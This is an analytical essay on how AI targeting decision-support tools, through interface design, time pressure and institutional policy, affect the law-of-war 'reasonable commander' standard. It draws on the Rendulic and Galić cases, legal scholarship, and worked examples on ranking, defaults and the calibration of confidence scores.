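# How Tool Design, Time Pressure and Institutional Policy Affect the Reasonable Commander in AI-Assisted Targeting

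## The reasonable commander standard and AI decision support

The reasonable commander standard is a test in the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), which limits how parties to a war may fight. Lawyers and courts use it to judge a decision to attack by asking whether a reasonably well-informed commander in the same circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have made the same decision. The phrase doesn't appear in any treaty. It grew out of court judgments and legal reports after the Second World War, because the treaty rules on attacks depend on what the attacker expects to happen, and applying them requires a way to judge whether those expectations were reasonable.

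Armed forces now use AI in targeting decisions. An AI decision-support system analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations, but a person decides whether to use force. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes such systems in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where they process drone, satellite and sensor data and propose targets. A commander who approves a strike may therefore be judging a target that software found, ranked and described.

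### Three rules and one strike

Suppose a commander is considering an air strike on a warehouse at the edge of a town. According to intelligence reports, the enemy stores artillery shells there. A farmer works the field behind the warehouse, and a row of houses stands across the road. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, sets three rules that the commander must satisfy before the strike.

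Under the rule of distinction, a party may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The warehouse is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse full of ammunition easily meets this test, but one that held shells last year and holds furniture today does not. If there is doubt about whether a building that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is being used for military purposes, the Protocol presumes that it is not.

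Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires a commander to do what is feasible to verify targets and to avoid or minimise civilian harm. Here that could mean a fresh drone pass to confirm that the shells are still there, a smaller bomb, or a strike at night when the farmer is at home. The commander must also warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, he must pick the one that endangers civilians least. In 2000 a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". It also said that, well before any single strike, a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence,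 and direct his forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets properly. Fewer precautions are feasible when time is short, whatever the reason.

The proportionality rule prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 51(5)(b) classes such attacks as indiscriminate, and article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on attacks, in the same terms, not to launch them. The rule concerns forecasts, and the ICTY's summary *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) highlights the words "expected" and "anticipated", as well as Germany's declaration, on ratifying the Protocol, against judging a commander by hindsight. If a strike kills forty people sheltering unseen in nearby houses, and no feasible check would have revealed them, their deaths do not make it disproportionate.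 A commander who expected excessive civilian harm has still broken the rule if the bomb fails to explode.

The ICTY's judgment in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial of a Bosnian Serb general over the siege of Sarajevo, sets out the order in which the rules apply. Those who plan an attack must first take all feasible precautions to verify that the target is military. Only once they have established this do they ask whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. A low casualty forecast therefore does not excuse a commander who skipped a feasible check. If a building taken for a military warehouse is actually a school, there is no military advantage to weigh against the civilian harm. The legal questions are then whether it was reasonable to believe the building was a military warehouse, and whether the staff did the verification available to them.

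The United States never ratified the Protocol, but much of its content also binds states as customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as binding. The committee of 2000 noted that the United States was not a party and added that the Protocol's definition of a military objective was generally accepted as custom. The Galić judges held that the ban on attacking civilians is customary law in every kind of armed conflict.

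### From honest judgement to reasonable judgement

Discussions of the standard usually start with General Lothar Rendulic's retreat through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, in the autumn of 1944. As he withdrew his German army, he had the province laid waste so that pursuing Soviet forces could not use it. After the war, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him alongside other generals in the Hostages case, named for the killing of hostages in the Balkans that made up much of the indictment. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) lists the wanton destruction of private and public property in Finnmark among the charges against him, to which he pleaded military necessity.

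The Soviet pursuit Rendulic feared did not come, and the judges accepted that in retrospect the destruction looked unnecessary. They acquitted him on that charge because, as Trabucco and Larsen summarise the holding, he had acted on his own judgement and on the information he had at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. The tribunal convicted him on other counts and, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, sentenced him to 20 years on 19 February 1948. The prosecution had translated only a few of several thousand pages of Norwegian evidence, so the judges did not see all the available information about him.

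The Rendulic rule protects commanders who make honest mistakes. It is less clear about how good their judgement has to be, because the tribunal emphasised honesty, and a careless commander can still be honest.

The 2000 committee moved the emphasis. It had to advise the prosecutor on whether NATO's air campaign of 1999 called for criminal investigation, and it found proportionality easy to state and hard to apply. At the extremes nobody disagrees. Bombing a refugee camp is plainly unlawful if the camp's only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not make an ammunition dump immune. Between those poles the committee listed questions that the treaty leaves open:

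- what relative values to give to military advantage and to harm to civilians
- what to count in each sum
- over what stretch of time and space to measure
- how much danger a commander must accept for his own forces in order to spare civilians

The committee conceded in paragraph 50 that the answers would vary with background. A human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably not assign the same relative values, and commanders from different doctrines and national histories would not always agree. The committee suggested using the values of the "reasonable military commander", and expected such commanders to agree in many cases, if not in close ones. It was advising a prosecutor, and no court had yet tested its suggestion.

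Three years later, the Galić judges used a version of the test in a judgment. Stanislav Galić had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo for almost two years, during which its troops sniped at and shelled the city's people. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties after making "reasonable use of the information available". The requirement of reasonable use was new. Under the Rendulic rule a court looks at what the commander knew, while under the Galić test it also looks at how he used that information. The test would give little protection to a commander who had a recent photograph of the warehouse on file but never opened it.

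The judges applied the test to one shelling in which half of the victims were soldiers, and still found that the attack, as planned, had clearly been expected to cause excessive civilian harm. They used reasonableness for distinction as well. A force may not attack an object that normally serves civilians when it is not reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and on his information, that the object is contributing to military action. (A criminal conviction takes more than failing these tests, since the prosecution must also prove the commander's state of mind.)

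Read literally, the Galić wording of the standard is stricter than the form lawyers usually cite. Under Galić, an attack fails the standard if a reasonable person *could* have expected excessive casualties. Under the usual form, a commander meets the standard if a reasonable counterpart could have made the same decision. In a close case, where reasonable people would disagree, the same attack would fail under Galić but pass under the usual form. Most later writing follows the more permissive form, which fits the committee's remark that there is room for argument in close cases.

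In a 2018 article in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law*, Ian Henderson and Kate Reece describe the standard as objective but qualified. It is objective because it is based on a hypothetical commander, not the actual one. The officer who ordered the warehouse strike would not meet it merely by sincerely believing that every building near the front was a lawful target. It is qualified because the hypothetical commander is placed in the real one's position, with a professional's training and experience and the information reasonably available at the time. If cloud had blocked the drones' view, the hypothetical commander would not have their footage either.

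This reading explains the case law well and shows where AI complicates the standard. "Circumstances" now include a screen, a ranked list and a pace of work that someone else chose. Klaudia Klonowska has these in mind when she argues, in the Lieber Institute's *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024), that reasonableness is more than a matter of individual judgement.

### Whose sense of what is reasonable

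The committee wrote of a commander, and the Galić judges wrote of a person. Whether that difference matters was at issue on the website Just Security, where Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen, three American specialists in the law of war, debated with Janina Dill, a political scientist at Oxford, whether the public's view of proportionality should count for anything. Blank, Corn and Jensen, as Klonowska quotes them in her Lieber Institute post, hold that both making and assessing these judgements require "a solid foundation of military operational experience". Dill answers that weighing military gain against human life is not a technical military judgement but one "informed by our most basic moral commitments".

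Each position fits a different part of the task. The commander first has to estimate how far the blast will carry, how many people live in the houses, and how much losing these shells will slow the enemy's guns. Experience helps with these estimates. It also helps an outsider see what the commander could and could not have found out in the time he had. Someone who reads about the strike afterwards, already knowing the death toll, easily underestimates those limits. But operational experience does not determine how many lives destroying the ammunition is worth, since even the committee expected experienced commanders from different armies to answer that question differently.

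If soldiers alone define the reasonable soldier, a gradual hardening of military practice will also loosen the law, but civilians may ask for care that nobody under fire could take. The most defensible reading of the two positions seems to be that military experience should govern the estimates and wider moral judgement should govern how they are weighed. This does not settle everything, because "military advantage" is partly a forecast and partly a view of what matters in the war.

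Decision-support software unsettles the division further because it supplies the estimates. The argument for deferring to a commander's experience is strongest when he, or officers he trained with, produced the forecast, and weaker when a model produced it. Experience then contributes the ability to notice that an estimate looks wrong.

### The targeting cycle and where software enters it

By the time a target reaches a commander, staff have usually worked on it already. The targeting cycle is the military process of setting objectives, choosing and striking targets, and assessing the results. US joint doctrine divides it into six phases, and NATO's version is much the same. Staff move back and forth between the phases and often work on several at once. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) traces where AI is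 used in a condensed four-phase cycle. The breakdown below maps those uses onto the six US phases and applies them to the warehouse.

1. End state and commander's objectives. The commander sets the aim, say to silence the artillery that is shelling a stretch of the front. Blanchard and Bruun regard useful AI support at this level as more an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming software may influence the aims indirectly.

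2. Target development and prioritisation. Analysts work out what keeps the guns firing, find the warehouse and build a file on it. Target vetting is a check on whether the intelligence that supports the proposed target is accurate; target validation is a separate check on whether striking it serves the objective and complies with the law and the rules of engagement. Armed forces reportedly use AI here already, to nominate targets and to rank them. Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other fixed objects. Other software flags individuals whose pattern of life resembles that of people already under suspicion.

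3. Capabilities analysis. Staff match weapons to the target and estimate the effects, including the civilian harm. One American company has advertised a chatbot, reportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict, to help choose the munition. Some commentators also expect AI to improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping the power and water lines that a blast would cut.

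4. Commander's decision and force assignment. The commander approves the strike and assigns aircraft to it. Much of the weighing that proportionality demands happens at this point, over a file that earlier phases have filled.

5. Mission execution. The crew find the warehouse, confirm it and release the weapon, or break off if something has changed. Software can track a target that moves. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.

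6. Assessment. Analysts establish what the strike destroyed and whom it hurt, and AI can assist with the damage assessment. If the civilian toll was higher than the estimate from the third phase, this is where the staff can learn it before the next strike.

The commander thus makes the legal decision late in the process, after most of the software has been used. By the time the file reaches him, a model may have picked the warehouse out of thousands of buildings, ranked it above other candidates and estimated the casualties. He does not see the buildings the model passed over, and he sees the evidence against selecting the warehouse only if someone designed the display to show it.

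How much time the commander has depends on the kind of targeting. Trabucco and Larsen separate deliberate targeting, where staff have planned for and approved known targets in advance, from dynamic targeting, where targets turn up too late for that process. A warehouse is normally a deliberate target, but if a truck leaves it carrying shells, the truck is a dynamic target, and the commander may have to decide on incomplete or unverified information. The legal rules and the steps are the same for both kinds of targeting.

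### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these from decision-support systems by their role in targeting. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, where they carry out decisions that people made earlier and in general terms, such as which type of target to engage. Decision-support systems can be used throughout the targeting cycle, and they inform a person's decision about a particular target. They can describe (trucks visit this warehouse nightly), forecast (the shells will move on Thursday) or prescribe (strike on Wednesday with this bomb). Each step from description to prescription leaves less of the reasoning to the user.

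An autonomous weapon that misclassifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of decision support therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

Whether a system supports a human decision or acts on its own can depend on its settings and the orders in force, even when the hardware is the same. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it alone. Even when a system only makes recommendations, the distinction is in doubt if an officer approves every one within seconds, because the software is then in effect making decisions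 that are formally his.

Trabucco and Larsen argue that AI decision support is in one respect nothing new for the reasonable commander. Technology has informed targeting for decades, the commander still authorises the attack, usually with a targeting board and legal advisers, and a recommendation is one input among several. But they also point out that these systems frame a military problem and its possible solutions as well as supplying data, and that nobody can retrace how an opaque model reached a recommendation or confirm that it worked as intended. A commander who can ask an analyst why she thinks a warehouse holds shells may have no way to ask the software. They conclude that a commander with reasonable doubts about a system's reliability must stop using it. This rule is sound but limited, because it depends on errors being visible enough to cause doubt.

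Two well-known tendencies make them less so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, as when an officer skips the drone pass because the system has already labelled the warehouse a depot. Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to a first number or suggestion. A commander who has read an estimate of two civilian deaths may stay close to two even after the live video shows a crowded street.

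## Is reasonableness a property of the commander or of the whole targeting system?

Lawyers have usually treated reasonableness as a quality of the commander, who applies training, experience, common sense and good faith to the facts at hand. In her Lieber Institute post, Klonowska argues that this leaves out much of what produces a targeting decision, including the available weapons, the software's design, the institution's goals and policies, and the rules of engagement. In her view, a reasonable decision results from all of these together with the commander's own judgement.

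Her argument has four steps, though she does not number them:

1. A commander's judgement depends on what information reaches him and in what form.
2. Decision-support systems select that information, put it in order and set the pace at which it arrives.
3. The quality of decisions therefore varies with the tool, the time and the policy, even when the commander is the same.
4. Armed forces should therefore design the whole targeting system for reasonableness, and anyone who judges an attack should assess the whole system.

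Experiments could disprove Step 3, which is a causal claim about what makes decisions better or worse, but they could not settle Step 4, which is a claim about what the law should require and whose conduct it should cover. Someone can consistently accept that a badly designed screen leads to bad decisions and still hold that the law should judge only the officer using it.

### How software comes between the commander and the facts

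Hardly anyone disputes step 1. As for step 2, sensors leave gaps before any algorithm is involved. Satellites pass at intervals, drones land to recharge, and heavy rain interrupts voice recordings. Klonowska points out that software then filters the data further. A vision model may process thousands of photographs and pass on only the few in which it detects a military missile vehicle. A reviewer may notice if the model mislabels a milk lorry in a compound as a missile vehicle, but may never see a photograph of children entering that compound.

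Software also sorts people into categories that somebody chose. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), gives the example of a system that looks for threats in how people walk or behave. It may flag a civilian with a disability as a threat because the training data doesn't include their gait. If the officer also finds an unusual gait suspicious, he has no reason to check. Greipl concludes that the law of armed conflict relies on an idealised decision-maker who is perfectly rational and in control of his tools.

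A commander may in principle ignore any recommendation, but Klonowska argues that when many arrive quickly, the steady flow creates a sense of urgency and ignoring one starts to feel like taking a risk.

Step 3 still does not follow automatically. A legal adviser, a second source or a staff that knows the software's habits might cancel out the effect of a poor display. Klonowska's post gives mechanisms and examples but no measurements. A proper test would give equally trained officers the same case with different displays, deadlines or policies, and count how often they caught a planted error. If officers did equally well under every condition, step 3 would be false and step 4 would lose its main support. Shiri Krebs, whom Klonowska cites, has studied how aerial images affect such judgements.

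Step 3 also leaves open whether a given tool helps or harms. Klonowska expects that a system offering several courses of action will encourage reflection, while one offering a single answer will discourage it. An average officer whose display shows the date next to every photograph might outperform an excellent officer working from a folder of undated ones.

However, more information is not enough on its own. In *Honest Errors?* (Hayashi and Lingaas, 2023), a re-examination of the Rendulic case and its legacy, Tae Hoon Kim considers whether modern information technology has delivered the clear picture of the battlefield that its advocates promised. According to Hayashi's summary in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), Kim found that abundant and accurate intelligence in Afghanistan and Iraq did little to prevent elementary mistakes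 caused by negligence, poor judgement and fatigue. This finding only partly supports step 3, because fatigue often depends on the duty roster, which an institution controls, but negligence can be the officer's own.

### Turning a judgement into a sum

The argument so far has been about the information a commander uses. International law scholars Taylor Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey worry that software also changes how he reasons.

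According to the Asser Institute's (2023) summary, Woodcock argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is contextual, qualitative and value-laden, whereas machine learning outputs rest on correlations. Suppose a model trained on past strikes rates the attack on the warehouse as proportionate because it resembles attacks that commanders approved. The resemblance may come from the thickness of the walls and the distance to the nearest house. If the enemy is about to abandon this stretch of the front, destroying the shells gains very little, but the model may have no data on the planned withdrawal. Woodcock concludes that such systems are unfit to make proportionality assessments, and that even their recommendations risk compromising the human decision.

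Her objection is strongest against software that outputs the verdict. A system that only estimates how many people live across the road leaves the weighing to the commander, but it can still influence what he weighs. If it counts residents but omits the water main under the road, he may think hard about the residents and never consider the hospital the main supplies.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes a wider habit she calls quantification, which means translating legal and ethical judgements into numeric thresholds and statistical models. The habit is older than AI. During the Vietnam War, American officials scored hamlets on enemy presence and government control to measure progress. Dorsey's main example is the casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths above which policy requires higher approval for a strike. The threshold determines who has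 to approve a strike, but a commander can easily come to treat it as the number of deaths the law allows. Forecasting software makes this even easier. If the forecast is four deaths and the threshold is five, the officer can approve the strike without anyone considering whether this target is worth four lives.

Dorsey overstates part of her case when she writes that this kind of data processing leaves no room for uncertainty or incomplete intelligence. Many models output probabilities, and software can flag an out-of-date photograph more reliably than a tired analyst can. She herself accepts that these tools may sometimes help protect civilians. Using numbers also doesn't rule out judgement, since a commander has to estimate deaths before weighing them. But she is right that a forecast covers only one part of the proportionality question, and that a display presenting it as the whole answer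 encourages the commander to skip the rest.

Targeting software also affects the standard of reasonableness itself, because military practice helps to define that standard. If a generation of officers learns its trade from the same software, a commander who approves whatever falls below the threshold will look normal beside his peers. In the most radical part of her argument, Klonowska claims that algorithms are changing what counts as reasonable, as well as making it harder to be reasonable.

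### From causes to legal duties

Cloud cover, exhaustion and enemy deception also affect the quality of decisions, but that alone does not make them subjects for legal assessment. Step 4 follows from step 3 only if people chose the conditions, could have chosen others, and could foresee their effect on decisions. This is true of software, deadlines and approval policies. Adding this premise makes step 4 more convincing but limits it to conditions that somebody controls.

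A second gap comes from the word "reasonable". Klonowska often applies it to outcomes, as when she writes of technologies that support reasonable targeting outcomes, but in law it describes conduct, whatever the result. Good design may increase the share of sound decisions without making any particular decision reasonable.

In *Empathy at War*, a chapter in the Hayashi and Lingaas volume, Valentin Jeutner (2023) distinguishes asking whether an act was reasonable from asking whether the commander acted as a reasonable commander would have. Only the second question requires the assessor to take another person's perspective. An assessor cannot take the perspective of a network of analysts, procedures and programs, so the reasonable commander standard cannot apply to the whole targeting system. The system needs a separate test, concerned with the care the organisation took.

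Lubin (2022), in *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency*, proposes a standard of reasonableness for the agency. He opens with an Israeli air strike in November 2019 that killed a family of eight at Deir al-Balah in Gaza. The army had listed the site as belonging to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had not reviewed since then whether the group still used the site, and it had never checked for civilians. The family, who were herders, had been living in shacks there for quite some time, but an officer could have read the target file carefully without learning about them.

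Lubin describes intelligence work as a cycle that runs from setting requirements through collection, processing and analysis to delivery, use and feedback, with verification throughout. The law of armed conflict has many rules on collection, such as the ban on torturing detainees for information. He finds that only the general duty in article 57 to take feasible precautions covers processing, analysis and verification, and lawyers disagree about whom that duty binds. The article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When Switzerland ratified the Protocol, it limited this to commanders at battalion or group level and above, while some scholars extend it to all military personnel who can influence the attack. Lubin argues that even the broadest reading would not cover a civilian agency that gathered the information months earlier. The responsibility therefore falls mainly on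 the commander, who often does not know how professionals verify intelligence and has no access to the raw material.

Strict orders from above do not solve the problem. In 2013 the Obama administration adopted a policy for counter-terrorism strikes that required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. In January 2015, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The United States did not know they were there. According to Lubin, the practical meaning of "near certainty" depended on assessment rules inside the intelligence agencies, which a president could hardly be expected to master.

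Lubin's remedy is a duty of care for states. A court would look at how well the state's intelligence services verified, debated and documented their conclusions. If unreasonable errors led to avoidable civilian harm, the state would owe compensation. Klonowska cites Lubin as arguing that the standard should apply to the intelligence analyst instead of the commander, but he places the duty on the state and expressly sets aside whether commanders or analysts should be personally liable.

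International tribunals have already judged organisations in a similar way. Lubin cites a 2004 award in which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission considered an Eritrean bombardment. The commission found a lack of essential care because the pilots and ground crew were "utterly inexperienced" and poorly prepared, and it also criticised Eritrea for failing to act afterwards to prevent a recurrence. The inexperience counted against the state, although it might help to excuse an individual pilot.

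*McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), a human rights case about soldiers who shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, is an even clearer example. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, based on what they had been told, that shooting was necessary. It still found the United Kingdom in breach because of how the authorities had controlled and organised the operation, including weaknesses in their intelligence assessments. The case is only an analogy for targeting in war, but it shows that a court can excuse the person who fired and still fault the organisation behind him.

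Even the Rendulic case looks different from this angle. According to the historians in Hayashi and Lingaas's book, Josef Terboven, the Nazi official who ran occupied Norway, wanted to devastate the north for political reasons, as the Norwegian government-in-exile might return there. Hitler approved the plan on 28 October 1944, and Rendulic gave the order the next day, although he and his senior officers saw it as a distraction from the retreat. The judges at Nuremberg concentrated on what one general believed about a Soviet advance, and never properly examined where the decision had come from. (Not every contributor faults them. Sean Watts considers the acquittal justified on the evidence the judges had.)

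The book's closing chapter, by Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale, applies the point to present-day militaries. A military distributes knowledge among its personnel and withholds some of it. Drone operators can hardly exceed their authority to inspect hidden target data, so whether their belief was reasonable may depend on how people higher up formed their judgements. Talbert and Wolfendale doubt that a mistake still counts as "honest" if the institution discourages its members from investigating such mistakes and taking responsibility for them. In a review of *Honest Errors?* (2025), a librarian of the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded from Kim's chapter that there is a strong case for also applying the reasonable commander test to the design and configuration of technology.

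### Objections from within the existing standard

A defender of the traditional view can answer that none of this is necessary, because the standard already accounts for information and circumstances. If the commander had a poor display, too little time or poor reports, the court will see that. Commanders already have a duty to set up an effective intelligence system, as the committee on NATO's bombing described.

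Taking account of bad conditions, however, normally means excusing the person who worked under them. A force can therefore lower what a court can expect of its officers by buying worse software and setting shorter deadlines. The duty to build an effective system ought to correct this, but Lubin complains that the committee merely replaced one vague phrase, "everything feasible", with another, "effective". The objection still establishes that a duty covering the wider system exists in outline, so the dispute is over what that duty requires.

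Others object that commanders have always depended on intermediaries, such as maps drawn by others and summaries prepared by their staff. Klonowska partly concedes this when she writes that reasonableness has "arguably" never been the product of a single mind, and Lubin's case studies include the bombing of Monte Cassino in 1944 and of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, both of which went wrong without machine learning. AI differs in that it works through far more material, far faster, and its outputs are harder to question. But these are differences of degree, and a summary that has passed through five offices can be just as opaque. The objection therefore weakens the claim that AI has transformed reasonableness, but not the case for judging organisations, since a duty of care for intelligence would have been useful in 1944.

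A third reply is that professionals should know the limits of their equipment. A commander should know that a classifier makes mistakes, just as a ship's officer knows that iron can throw off a compass. This reply holds against a commander who had the means to check and did not use them. But knowing that a system is wrong one time in ten does not tell a commander whether it is wrong about this warehouse. To find that out, he needs another source and time to consult it, which someone else may have removed. The error rate may also be unreliable. Klonowska notes that accuracy rates come from controlled tests and may not describe a system that keeps changing as it takes in battlefield data.

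The best reply to the traditional view starts from the standard's own wording. Under the Galić test, a court considers whether the attacker made reasonable use of the information "available to him or her". Suppose that the database contains last week's photograph of men loading sofas outside the warehouse. The model processed the photograph, gave it little weight and displayed only a final score. Whether the photograph was "available" depends on what the word means:

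- *What the screen displayed.* The photograph was not available. On this reading, an armed force can reduce what its commanders answer for by showing them less.
- *Everything the system could draw on.* The photograph was available, along with millions of other records that no human being could read. Klonowska comes close to this reading when she describes the available information as all the information to which the algorithm had access and on which it based its selection.
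- *What the commander could have found with the means and time he had.* The answer depends on whether he could open the underlying images, and whether he had the minutes to do it.

The last reading fits the Galić wording best, because "reasonable use" implies some effort and "to him or her" ties availability to a person. But it also means a search button or ten spare minutes changes what the commander is legally expected to know. A court would have to examine how others had designed his workplace to decide whether he had met the standard. Hayashi's Lieber Institute post leaves open what "available" should mean when the decision-maker may be "human or otherwise".

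### Two commanders and the same mistake

In a hypothetical case, two equally able commanders, Ames and Brandt, serve in different headquarters of the same army. Each receives a recommendation to strike the same warehouse. It once stored shells, but they were removed months ago and the building is now a furniture workshop. Both commanders approve the strike, which would kill the same twelve people whichever of them ordered it.

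Ames sees one line, "ammunition store, 0.91", with buttons to approve or reject it. He has 20 seconds before the next recommendation replaces it. There is no emergency, since any shells in the building would still be there tomorrow. Brandt sees three options: strike tonight, send a drone at dawn and then decide, or bomb the track that supply lorries use. Below these, she sees the photograph the identification is based on, dated fourteen months earlier. She has 30 minutes to decide, and a drone is available.

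Brandt clearly failed to take a feasible precaution, because a reasonable commander in her position would have noticed the date and sent the drone. Ames's case is less clear. If earlier recommendations with similar scores had proved correct, a reasonable commander with the same screen and the same 20 seconds might well have approved too. In that case, Ames meets the standard in its usual form, and only Brandt, who was better equipped, is in breach.

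This verdict on Brandt and Ames is fair enough, because Brandt had a real chance to discover the mistake and Ames did not. But ending the inquiry there would be unacceptable, because an army that equipped all its headquarters like Ames's could repeat the mistake every week without any commander falling short. The dated photograph was in the database in both cases. Someone decided that Ames would not see it, and someone gave him a 20-second limit when nothing on the battlefield required one. An assessment of the whole system would examine those choices.

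A traditional lawyer might answer that a reasonable commander in Ames's chair would have pressed "reject", because he could not verify the target and had no reason to hurry. This is a good answer, but Ames knows nothing that counts against this particular warehouse. He would be rejecting it because the process gives him no way to check it, and the same is true of every other recommendation in the queue. He would in effect be rejecting the whole system, alone and in 20 seconds. If the law requires this of him, it already requires an assessment of the whole system, but from the person in the worst position to make it.

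But the example does not support step 3. Both commanders made the same mistake, so the conditions made no difference in this case. The causal claim is about many decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each headquarters receives 100 mistaken recommendations a year, and that officers working under Brandt's conditions reject 70 of them while officers working under Ames's reject 10. The difference in conditions then accounts for 60 mistaken strikes a year. Someone would have to compare the two headquarters to discover this, because each of the 90 approvals in Ames's headquarters, read alone, would look like an ordinary error by a competent officer. Officers in Brandt's headquarters would still approve 30 mistaken strikes, and some of those officers, like her, would have had the old date on the screen and a drone standing by.

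## How a targeting interface shapes what a commander sees and chooses

Before a target reaches a screen like Ames's or Brandt's, designers have decided what the software discards, how it orders the rest, and how much effort it takes to reject a target. The same warehouse, now a furniture workshop, can show where these decisions take effect. All its figures are invented.

### Filtering and ranking

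Drones and satellites have photographed 10,000 buildings in the district. No staff could look at them all, so a vision model scores each building and passes on those above a threshold. A higher threshold shortens the list and leaves analysts fewer ordinary buildings to weed out, but it also misses more real depots.

The choice of photographs sent with a warehouse flagged as a target matters especially to the officer at the end of the process. In a poor design, the software forwards only pictures that match the category "ammunition store", so everything in the file supports that label. A better design adds the strongest evidence against it, such as last week's photograph of men loading sofas. It also includes a "none of these" category, because a model that can choose only between depots, barracks and command posts must classify a furniture workshop as one of them.

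The better design takes more time. If an analyst spends two minutes on contrary evidence for each of 200 candidates a day, that adds almost seven hours of work. Software is also worse at recognising that a photograph counts against a target than at matching one to a category. Evidence about the listed buildings doesn't help assess the ones the model left out, so someone also has to check a random sample of those.

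The warehouse then goes onto a ranked list. Suppose the software combines three ratings into one score, with weights of 0.5 for military value, 0.3 for strength of identification and 0.2 for ease of attack.

| Candidate | Military value | Strength of identification | Ease of attack | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Radio mast | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

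The warehouse ranks first because of its value and because an aircraft happens to be nearby, even though its identification rating is much weaker than the other target's. An officer who sees only "0.80" may mistake the number for a measure of certainty.

A better list keeps the ratings in separate columns and excludes any candidate whose identification falls below a set minimum. The officer then has to weigh the columns himself, which is slower, and two officers may order the same list differently. But whoever chose the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the single score also had to weigh the ratings, only in advance. Inside Story's review of a book on the American military's Maven programme makes the same point about AI-supported weapons in general, that their settings result from the choices of human designers and users.

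### Options and defaults

Offering a commander several courses of action may encourage reflection, as Klonowska expects in her Lieber Institute post, depending on what the options are. If the options are three different bombs to use on the warehouse, all three are based on the assumption that it is a depot. Options help more when they differ on whether to strike at all or on what to find out first, as with Brandt's dawn drone flight. But if one model writes all the options from the same old photograph, they can all contain the same mistake.

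Several options also take more work to prepare and more time to read. Staff have to confirm that a drone is free and that the operation can tolerate the delay. Spending ten minutes comparing options does little harm when the target is the warehouse, which can't move. If the target is a truck carrying shells, the officer may lose it while he reads, so for moving targets it might make sense for the screen to show one recommendation and always include the option to keep watching.

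The default is what happens when the officer does nothing or takes the easiest option. Some designs highlight "approve" and let the officer select it with one key, but require a written reason for a rejection. At worst, the software forwards the target automatically when time runs out. The law presumes that a house or school is in civilian use when there is doubt, and automatic forwarding would reverse that presumption.

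A better design does nothing until the officer acts, and requires him to open the newest photograph and enter the building's current military use before he can approve the target. If this takes 30 seconds per target, it adds 100 minutes to a day of 200 targets. The check can also become less effective with repetition, because people who must fill in the same box 200 times learn to type the same phrase. Waiting for the officer is a safe default when the target is a warehouse, but a crew may die if it waits while a missile approaches.

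### Why a tested confidence score may fail in the field

The approval screen shows "ammunition store, 0.91". This means a 91 per cent chance that the building is an ammunition store only if the score is calibrated, so that about 91 per cent of buildings with that score are ammunition stores. Most people would read it as a 91 per cent chance, but a classifier's raw output often measures only how much better one category fits than the others. Developers can calibrate the scores using test cases with known answers, but the calibration holds only where conditions resemble the test.

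A smaller share of a model's flags will be correct if depots are rarer in the field than they were in testing. Suppose that developers test a model on 1,000 buildings, half of them depots, and that it flags 90 per cent of the depots and 5 per cent of the other buildings. It flags 450 depots and 25 other buildings, so about 95 per cent of its flags are correct. In the district, only 100 of the 10,000 buildings are depots. At the same rates, the model flags 90 depots and 495 other buildings, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are correct. The model is as good at telling depots from other buildings as it was in the test, but a commander who relies on the test figure of 95 per cent would be wrong about most of the flagged buildings.

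The rates can also change if snow covers the roofs, the drone flies at a different angle, or local builders use the same loading doors for workshops and depots. An enemy who works out which features the model detects can move the shells into a building that lacks those features. Testers know what each building is, but in war a strike may destroy the evidence and nobody inspects the buildings the model did not flag, so these mistakes are hard to discover. Klonowska adds that accuracy and confidence figures tend to legitimise a system, and by extension the targets it produces. The 95 per cent from the test can thus make a target seem more credible even though that target was not part of the test.

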